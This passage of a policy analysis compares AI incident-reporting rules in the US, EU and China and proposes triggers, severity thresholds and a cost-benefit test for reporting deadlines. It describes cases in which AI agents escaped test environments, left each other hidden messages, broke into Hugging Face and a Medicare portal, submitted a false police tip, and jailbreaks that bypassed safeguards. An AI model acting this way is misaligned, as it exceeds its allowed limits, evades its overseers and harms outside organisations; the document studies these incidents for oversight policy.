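These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than for a security breach, presumably because a breach can spread before the authorities learn of it.

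If the March break-in counts as a serious breach, the Code gives the company until Saturday 20 March to report it. It is less certain that the break-in meets the Act's own definition, since copying files need not cause any of the harms listed there. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether it had to.

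Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can point to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign, as Meta decided in 2025, must show compliance in some other way, and its only reporting deadline is the Act's phrase "without undue delay". Article 55 binds both, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

European authorities also receive some information even when no incident has occurred. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. The notice gives a rough indication of the model's capability, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, but it contains no test results.

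The Code goes further by requiring signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the market, describing their evaluations, the risks they found and their safeguards. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. No American law in force has an equivalent. The power-grid result would belong in such a report. The jailbreak of 1 March might well require an update, because it defeats a safeguard against biological weapons. The AI Office might wait a while for that update, since the Code allows a reasonable time to complete one.

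### Federal law: a revoked order and a pending bill

For about 15 months, the United States had a federal reporting requirement that could have covered the power-grid result. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the Commerce Department their safety test results and to describe their training plans and how they protected model weights. The order set its initial threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted.

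The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

General American laws cover some of what remains. Merken and Scarcella list two disclosure requirements that could apply to an AI incident. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal information. Both requirements would apply to an AI developer as they would to a retailer, and the duty to disclose depends on the incident's effect on investors or personal data.

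A bill in the House of Representatives would require earlier reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents.

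Under this bill, the company would probably have to report the power-grid result by 15 March and the break-in by 22 March. Whether the jailbreak would count is less clear. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Officials could adjust the thresholds as models improve, but companies would not know exactly what to report until the department set them.

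Like the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, the bill would let the government learn of a capability before anyone misused it. The bill had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

### The White House directive of October 2026

The White House began demanding reports before Congress acted. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The next day, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents.

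The task force's statement to the news outlet Axios described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Companies must report any instance of "rogue behavior" involving their products and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

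The task force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies can infer that they should report quickly, but not whether that means within six hours or six days.

The trigger is much broader than those in the state laws. It doesn't require injuries or a catastrophic risk, so it would cover the March break-in and probably any incident like the visa applications. On its face, it would not cover the power-grid result, because the model did what its testers asked. A jailbreak is a borderline case because the model behaves in a way its developer tried to prevent, but at a user's request.

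Officials can call this duty mandatory because they present it as a matter of national security and expect companies to cooperate on such matters. They could also point to the accord on AI that President Trump signed with industry leaders in September, which he has called "morally binding". Neither creates a legal duty in the usual sense, which would require a statute, a regulation based on one, or a contract. Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act as its basis, and the current administration might be able to use the same law. But Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

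A developer that ignored the directive would still take a risk, because the federal government buys AI services and could respond with hostile regulation or by withholding contracts. This risk may be enough to make large companies comply. It is a weaker basis for a permanent reporting system, because a company cannot tell in advance what counts as a breach or challenge a penalty that no rule defines.

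### The planned reporting process

Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, is responsible for building a system for these reports. According to Stan, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. If it becomes binding, it could be the first American reporting mandate to explicitly require reports of jailbreaks.

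The process was apparently not yet in public use by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta described companies as still making their own reporting decisions. Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) that the task force had 120 days from adopting its charter on 15 October to answer broader questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

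The most important terms will remain unknown until Michael's team publishes a procedure. A duty to report every jailbreak would cover everything from a rude joke to the biological weapon instructions of 1 March. The team will also have to decide whether a developer must describe the method or only state that one exists. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the other developers would need the method, but it is also the most dangerous part of the report if it leaks.

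### Voluntary advice on notifying the government

Eleven days after the task force called reporting an obligation, federal agencies released advice that treats it as voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST is the US standards agency, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity. The last three practices cover reporting: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. In its press release, the NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged organisations to adopt the practices.

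The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the company's network controls had stopped the agent on 15 March just before it reached the stranger's server, the event could count as a near miss, or as an incident if the agent had already broken through other controls.

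NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to prepare for reporting by setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, rehearsing their reporting, and opening a channel through which affected outsiders can reach them. Such a channel would have helped the stranger whose server was broken into, who might have noticed the intrusion before the company did.

The definition leaves out jailbreaks, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The practices therefore cover only part of what Michael's process is supposed to collect, and a developer that used this definition for all its federal reports would leave out most misuse.

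Parts of the federal advice are still at an early stage. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reported on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. It listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among AI developers, deployers and users as areas for further work.

### China: the software rules may already reach some AI products

China's 2021 vulnerability regulations cover network products in general, so a Chinese developer would probably have 48 hours to report an ordinary security error in its chatbot app, such as one that exposed users' conversations. It is less clear whether the industry ministry would treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability, because the regulations concern network security and a jailbreak need not expose data or give anyone access to a computer.

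China is also separately extending its emergency framework to cover severe risks from advanced AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The framework has phases for prevention, warning, response and recovery. As of November 2025, the concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning were still being developed. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would fit in the warning phase, but the planned extension does not itself create one.

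### Which duties apply before any harm

The table covers flaws and capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone.

| Rule or proposal | Flaw before harm | Capability before harm | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incident reports | Only if a model deceives its developer and this shows a higher catastrophic risk | No | In force |
| California SB 53, risk summaries | Possibly, as part of a risk assessment | Yes, if the developer assesses it as a risk of internal use | In force for large developers |
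| New York RAISE Act, incident reports | Essentially as in California | No | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports | Essentially as in California | No | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No, though non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches | No | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | No | Indirectly, through computing power | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, model reports | Possibly, if the flaw undermines the case for the model's safety | Yes | Voluntary |
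| White House directive | Yes for rogue behaviour; unclear for jailbreaks | Probably not | Officials call it mandatory, but named no penalty |
| Planned federal process | Yes, including jailbreaks | Unclear | Apparently unpublished |
| House bill, AI Incident Reporting Act | Depends on thresholds the Commerce Department would set | Yes | Not law |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes for uninstructed actions by agents; no for jailbreaks | No | Voluntary |
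| China, 2021 vulnerability regulations | Probably for ordinary vulnerabilities in AI software; unclear for jailbreaks | No | In force |

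## Which AI flaws should trigger a report

A reporting duty needs a trigger that a company can recognise when it occurs and officials can check afterwards. This is fairly easy for software. Products have names and version numbers, so everyone knows what a report is about, and an attack often leaves traces on a computer the attacker had no right to enter. Makers also score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Neither the Chinese nor the European trigger depends on the score, but it helps recipients decide which reports to read first. AI flaws often lack all of these features.

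### Where the software triggers fail

It can be hard even to identify which product has the flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. While judging the entries, the organisers found that they had connected a separate filter, meant to catch harmful requests, more permissively than they expected. The filter prompted OLMo to refuse a harmful request instead of refusing it directly, which made jailbreaks easier. The weakness was in the connection between the filter and the model, so a duty to report flaws in "a model" might not have covered it.

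Exploitation is harder to define than the product. Someone who exploits a software vulnerability typically enters a system without the owner's permission, but someone who uses a jailbreak may be a paying customer typing a request. The answer may also be harmless. The DEF CON judges sometimes could not decide whether an answer was harmful without knowing the user's purpose, and a developer reading its account records has the same difficulty.

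A capability has no single moment of discovery, because testers estimate it from results that depend on the tools and computing time they allow the model and on whether several copies of it can work together. One team may find a dangerous capability in March that a less thorough team, testing the same model, misses until June. A reporting deadline that runs from "discovery" would start three months later for the less thorough team.

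### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May. OpenAI had intended many of the agents in its training runs to work alone and without internet access, but they found they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. On 26 May, an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the messages or how much they mattered.

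On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents were online and exchanging messages again. They were working on a test of hacking skill that included 198 tasks no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July, they used exposed passwords and previously unknown vulnerabilities to get into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack the company. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

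Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day its investigators linked the attack to the company's own agents. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. It also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, and in August it published a full technical report.

### Why several laws arguably did not cover it

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared these events with California's definition of a critical safety incident, which the New York and Illinois laws share. Only the category of deception by a model could apply, because nobody suffered the harm that the others require. It has three conditions:

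- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but they may simply have tried every available means of solving their tasks. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reports that concealment was not the main problem, judging by a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August. Some agents' written reasoning apparently acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate.
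- The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agents arguably met this condition, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- The event must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and mass casualties were a remote prospect.

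A company would therefore have to settle difficult questions about its agents' behaviour before it knew whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information. Their objection is convincing, especially since California requires so little in the initial report.

The EU's AI Act raises different doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The break-in arguably caused none of the harms that the Act lists, although the Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argues that the duty to report incidents applies only to marketed models. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how the law treats a model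 that escapes from a closed test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) disagree with Küsters in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that OpenAI had to report this incident, though future ones may fall outside the Act.

The Commission has not settled the question. In October, it asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations during testing. By early December, it was preparing formal investigations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company might therefore be fined over an incident it had no duty to report.

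Without a clear trigger, OpenAI has reported some borderline incidents and not others. It filed an EU report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and made about 18,000 posts, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A European Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

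Software rules would have covered a different part of the Hugging Face case. Under a rule like China's, once the maker of the package server learned of the vulnerabilities the agents used, it would have had to report them. Its report would have helped other users of the server, but the maker would not have had to disclose that AI agents had found the vulnerabilities without being instructed to.

### Control incidents as a repair

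The voluntary practices of October 2026 from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define control incidents and near misses without requiring harm. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but an agent could cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

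Under this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident by 26 May, when an agent got around the restriction on internet access. A mandatory report then would have come about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A reporting requirement might not have prevented the attack, because the team that saw the early activity would have had to recognise it as reportable. But a clear definition would have given the team a reason to tell the people responsible for reporting.

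The definition would need more work before it could serve as a legal trigger. It does not define "significant", and NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as an area for future work. Lawmakers would also need a separate trigger for jailbreaks, which the definition does not cover.

### A jailbreak that nobody has misused

Suppose that at 10:00 on Monday 5 April 2027, a tester at the invented San Francisco company finds a prompt that makes its model write malware. By Wednesday morning, her colleagues have shown that the prompt also works for explosives, nerve agents and biological weapons. They see no sign that anyone outside the company knows of it. But on 19 April, account records show that a customer has used the prompt to get ransomware. On 3 May, that ransomware shuts down a German hospital's systems and a patient dies.

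| Rule | 5 April: testers find the jailbreak | 19 April: the company learns of misuse | 3 May: a patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-style discovery rule, extended to jailbreaks | Report due within 48 hours | Already reported | Already reported |
| EU-style exploitation rule, extended to jailbreaks | No report | Report due within 24 hours, if the misuse counts as exploitation | Report due if the misuse did not count before |
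| California SB 53, incident reports | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No report | No report | Report due once the company learns of its model's role |

The discovery rule gives the government the earliest warning, but the report is due on Wednesday at 10:00, when the company has only just learned how widely the jailbreak works. The rule would also cover trivial jailbreaks.

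Lawmakers could not simply copy the EU's exploitation rule, because the customer had permission to use the model. They could instead define exploitation as obtaining material that the safeguards are meant to block. That definition would cover the ransomware case, but also students who share jailbreaks for fun and researchers who test them.

As in the earlier example of a hospital attack, the patient's death would have to be reported under the AI Act but probably not in California. For the four weeks before the death, neither AI law requires the company to tell authorities about a jailbreak that could help someone make a nerve agent, unless the company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has to update its report on the model.

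### Severity thresholds for jailbreaks

Governments could close this gap by requiring developers to report any jailbreak that reaches a certain severity, whether or not anyone has misused it. A dispute in June 2026 showed that there was no agreed way to measure severity. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

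The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

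A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A severity scale could have shown whether the two sides disagreed about the danger of the jailbreak or about how Anthropic had behaved, though it could not have settled a dispute about trust.

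Anthropic has since published a draft scale, developed with industry partners and feedback from the government. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds together scores for four qualities:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets it works on.
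- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a CJS of 0 regardless of its other qualities. Assessors can raise, but not lower, the level that the scores produce. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored at or near 0.

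A threshold of this kind would filter out many trivial reports. At DEF CON, participants submitted 200 flaw reports in two days, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. At first the judges paid $50 for interesting failures that involved a single prompt, but they received so many jailbreaks that by the end of the first day they required proof of a more general failure. One frustrated participant then produced systematic demonstrations and won several larger awards. The stricter standard reduced the number of reports and improved some of them. Developers under a mandate would not be competing for prizes, but fear of a penalty could lead them to report trivial flaws just as freely.

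The draft scale has serious gaps as a legal trigger, though. It covers only cyber misuse, so it would rate the April jailbreak for malware but not for nerve agents. It also gives a discoverability score of 0 to a technique that took months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a legal threshold based on the total score could exclude a dangerous jailbreak while it is still secret, when the government has the most time to prepare. Lawmakers should leave discoverability out of the trigger or assume that the technique will leak.

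Capability gain also shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software, made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the vulnerability. The jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. To apply this test, a developer has to know what its competitors' models can do, and it has an interest in concluding that they can do as much as its own.

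A law could limit this problem by requiring developers to report each flaw in the two highest levels individually, submit regular counts of the rest, and give a short reason for each score. Officials could then check a sample and notice if one developer rated almost every jailbreak as minor.

### Capability thresholds

The 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for disclosing dual-use capabilities would let the government learn about a dangerous model before anyone jailbreaks or loses control of it. The number of reports is less of a problem here, because few companies train the most advanced models. Deciding which results should require a report is harder.

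Lawmakers could require a report when a model scores above a set level on a specified evaluation. The company could then count its deadline from the day the evaluation was completed, but the rule would miss capabilities that nobody tests for and could also miss those that appear only when agents cooperate. OpenAI found that its agents, by sharing discoveries and computing power, achieved far more than any of them might have alone. Testing one agent at a time could have led the company to underestimate what the model could do at Hugging Face.

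A broader trigger would catch more of these cases. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as unexpected results and signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking. But a company cannot easily tell what officials already know, and the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions were too vague. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories and drop events once officials understand them well. Combining a fixed list of evaluations with a duty to report unexpected results of similar seriousness would probably miss less than using either alone.

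Regular disclosure avoids the need for a threshold. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could help officials follow models that a company uses internally, whether or not it later releases them. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than public ones, and companies may run them with fewer safeguards. But officials who know that AI does more of a company's research would still not know what the next model can do, so they would still need capability reports.

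### Near misses

The early events at OpenAI are the best argument for requiring reports before anyone outside the company is harmed. Such reports might also have helped other developers. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, developers could learn what to check from a report of another company's near miss.

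Near misses are also the most likely to flood the government with reports. OpenAI's review of one training run found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and environment. Küsters points out that a developer may have millions of records of agents' work to search for such behaviour. If every attempt created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, the developer could have to send the government thousands of reports about attempts that achieved nothing.

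The EU's Code of Practice largely leaves companies to handle near misses internally. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the AI Act never mentions near misses, while the Code tells developers to consider them when identifying risks. Developers must also reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. This avoids swamping regulators with too many reports, but it relies on the company to recognise what an event means. At OpenAI, information about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it.

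A mandate could require an individual report only when the same weakness might exist at another developer. Suppose an engineer discovers that a widely used testing tool has left agents connected to the internet for a week, although none of them used the connection. The company should report this, because its competitors may use the same tool. If an agent tries to get past an access restriction and fails, the company can record the attempt and include it in a periodic total. Arnold and Llerena argue that a broad trigger is reasonable when each report requires little. A report on the testing tool could identify the software, the faulty setting and the correction in a few lines.

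## How quickly governments should be told

Legal deadlines for a first report range from six hours for a cyber incident in India to 15 days for a critical safety incident in California. A short deadline gives officials more time to act, but the information they receive is less reliable, and they may hold the details of an unfixed flaw for longer.

### What early notice can achieve

Early notice can lead other companies to look for the same problem. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. By 30 July it had found three cases in which a Claude model had got into another organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. OpenAI's disclosure was public, but a government that had received a confidential report could have passed on much the same warning.

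A recipient of reports from several companies may also notice that they describe one problem. In software, this is often a single attacker using the same method on many targets, each of which sees only its own logs. In AI in 2026, the common factor was a supplier, Irregular, which tests models for developers and ran the tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes all of these break-ins to the same issue and told the developers about it in late July. The four companies disclosed them separately over seven weeks, so break-ins caused by one supplier's faulty set-up looked unrelated. If each company had promptly sent the same agency a report naming Irregular, officials could have made the connection by early August. The gain might have been small,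 because Irregular had already found the fault, but officials could have told other developers to check their own suppliers.

The most direct benefit is that whoever runs the vulnerable system can protect it. Four days after OpenAI told an Australian agency about a flaw in one of the agency's websites, the agency was already strengthening the site.

### What early notice costs

Early reports leave things out. Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. The company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found these transcripts and discovered a fourth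 break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Reporting also takes up the time of people who are trying to contain the problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the federal practices of October 2026 call for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and find the root cause. A law that required the results of all this work within 72 hours would take time away from the repair. Reports take up the recipients' time too. The Australian agency's analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's report, and a false alarm could have taken up much of that time as well.

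Finally, each report increases the number of people who know about an unfixed flaw. When Anthropic published an account of its models' actions on real websites in October, it left out the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). A confidential report to a government carries less risk than publication, but it usually has to include the kind of details that Anthropic withheld.

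### A test for deadlines

Earlier notice is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than the expected harm from a leak or misuse, plus the cost of reporting. As a formula:

d × r × H × a > p × L + C

- **d** is the number of days gained, compared with reporting at some later date.
- **r** is the expected number of attacks per day while the flaw is open.
- **H** is the harm that one attack does.
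- **a** is the share of that harm that the recipient can prevent once it has the report.
- **p** is the extra chance that someone leaks or misuses the report because it arrived early.
- **L** is the harm that such a leak or misuse would do.
- **C** is the extra cost of reporting early, including responders' lost time and false alarms.

The Dutch company from the earlier example learns of an error in its file-transfer program on 2 November and releases a patch on 20 November. Lawmakers want to know whether it should tell the government on 4 November or 16 days later, when the patch is released, so d is 16. The other numbers here are invented. Attackers hit one of the company's customers every 100 days on average, so r is 0.01, and each attack costs €10 million. The government can prevent half of that harm by telling hospitals and other important customers to switch off file sharing. Early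 notice therefore averts 16 × 0.01 × €10 million × 0.5, or €800,000. There is a 2% chance that the report leaks and causes €20 million of harm, an expected cost of €400,000, and reporting early costs another €20,000. The total cost of €420,000 is less than the €800,000 averted, so the company should report on 4 November.

The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Invented case | Harm averted | Expected harm from a leak or misuse | Cost of reporting | Is early notice worthwhile? |
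|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch takes 18 days; recipient can warn customers | €800,000 | €400,000 | €20,000 | Yes |
| Patch takes 18 days; recipient cannot act | €0 | €400,000 | €20,000 | No |
| Patch takes nine days; recipient can warn customers | €350,000 | €400,000 | €20,000 | No |
| Jailbreak with no full fix; report includes the method | €900,000 | €4 million | €20,000 | No |
| Jailbreak with no full fix; report leaves the method out | €540,000 | €100,000 | €20,000 | Yes |

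If the recipient cannot act on the report, an early deadline only adds risk. With these numbers, the government would have to prevent at least 26% of the harm to justify being told about the error on 4 November. A ministry that files reports without warning anyone would not meet that threshold, however short its deadline.

The time a maker needs to write a patch matters almost as much. If a patch takes only the nine days that Mandiant measured, a 48-hour deadline gains seven days. In this example, early notice has to gain more than eight days for its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks. The case for an early deadline is therefore stronger for products that take months to repair, such as industrial equipment, than for a phone app that its maker can update in a week.

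Attackers who use AI probably strengthen the case for early notice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the makers had no time between disclosure and the first attack. If AI doubled the number of attacks in the example, early notice would be worthwhile even for the nine-day patch. The effect on leaks is harder to predict. An attacker with a capable agent can turn a leaked description into a working attack sooner, which makes a leak more harmful. But the leak helps the attacker little if the agent could easily have found the flaw without it. Secrecy is therefore most useful for flaws that are hard to find, and governments have the least reason to delay notice of ones that are easy to find.

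### When no full fix exists

For a jailbreak, there may be no patch day to compare with. Suppose a European developer finds a jailbreak that it can only partly block until it replaces the model in 180 days. If attacks are as frequent and as costly as in the software case, the expected harm is €18 million. The government can prevent only 5% of that, or €0.9 million, mostly by telling likely targets what to expect. A leak would do much more damage than in the software case because the method would stay useful for months. If there is a 10% chance of a leak that causes €40 million of harm, sending the method adds €4 million in expected harm, so the developer should not send it.

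An AI developer could send the government a warning that describes what a jailbreak makes possible without explaining how to do it. This would help the government slightly less than a report that included the method, but a leak would do little harm, so the warning would be worth sending.

The answer changes again if the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, because the government could prevent far more harm by passing the method on to those companies. In this example, sending the government the method is the better choice if the government can prevent at least about a quarter of the harm. A recipient that is not allowed to warn other developers will rarely be able to prevent that much.

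These calculations are only as accurate as the estimates used in them, and nobody knows most of the quantities in advance. Lawmakers also have to set one deadline for many different flaws. The test is still useful because lawmakers who apply it have to state what they expect the recipient to do with the extra days. It also counts harm to everyone, including people abroad, so a government that wants to use flaws for spying would get a different answer.

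### Four delays in 2026

In four AI cases from 2026, officials or journalists criticised a developer for being slow to disclose what its model had done.

| Case | When the model acted | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, State Department visa form | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October |
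| Anthropic, Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Google, three companies' systems | May | By late July | By 18 September |

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, for another 29 days.

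OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. The known harm from the delay is that the people running a government server went those 29 days without being told of a way into it that OpenAI knew about. Anyone else who found it could have run commands on the server without a password. Early notice would have passed the test easily, because Services Australia could close the hole itself and telling it privately carried little risk. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

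The Australian government then lost more time. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, while the flaw remained open. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said that in retrospect it would have been better to tell government officials directly.

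The 20 visa applications to the State Department began when Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of the form to fill out. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that, according to Hoefer. All the applications were incomplete and none were processed, and Aydogan reports that no agency systems were compromised, so the delay apparently harmed nobody. But the first application came in May and the other 19 in August, so Anthropic could probably have prevented those 19 if it had noticed the first one in May.

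Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone matching a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The delay did no harm here either, because the police system happened to mark the tip as spam and homicide investigators never received it. If the tip had got through, detectives might have followed a false lead for weeks, including the nine days after Anthropic knew the tip was false.

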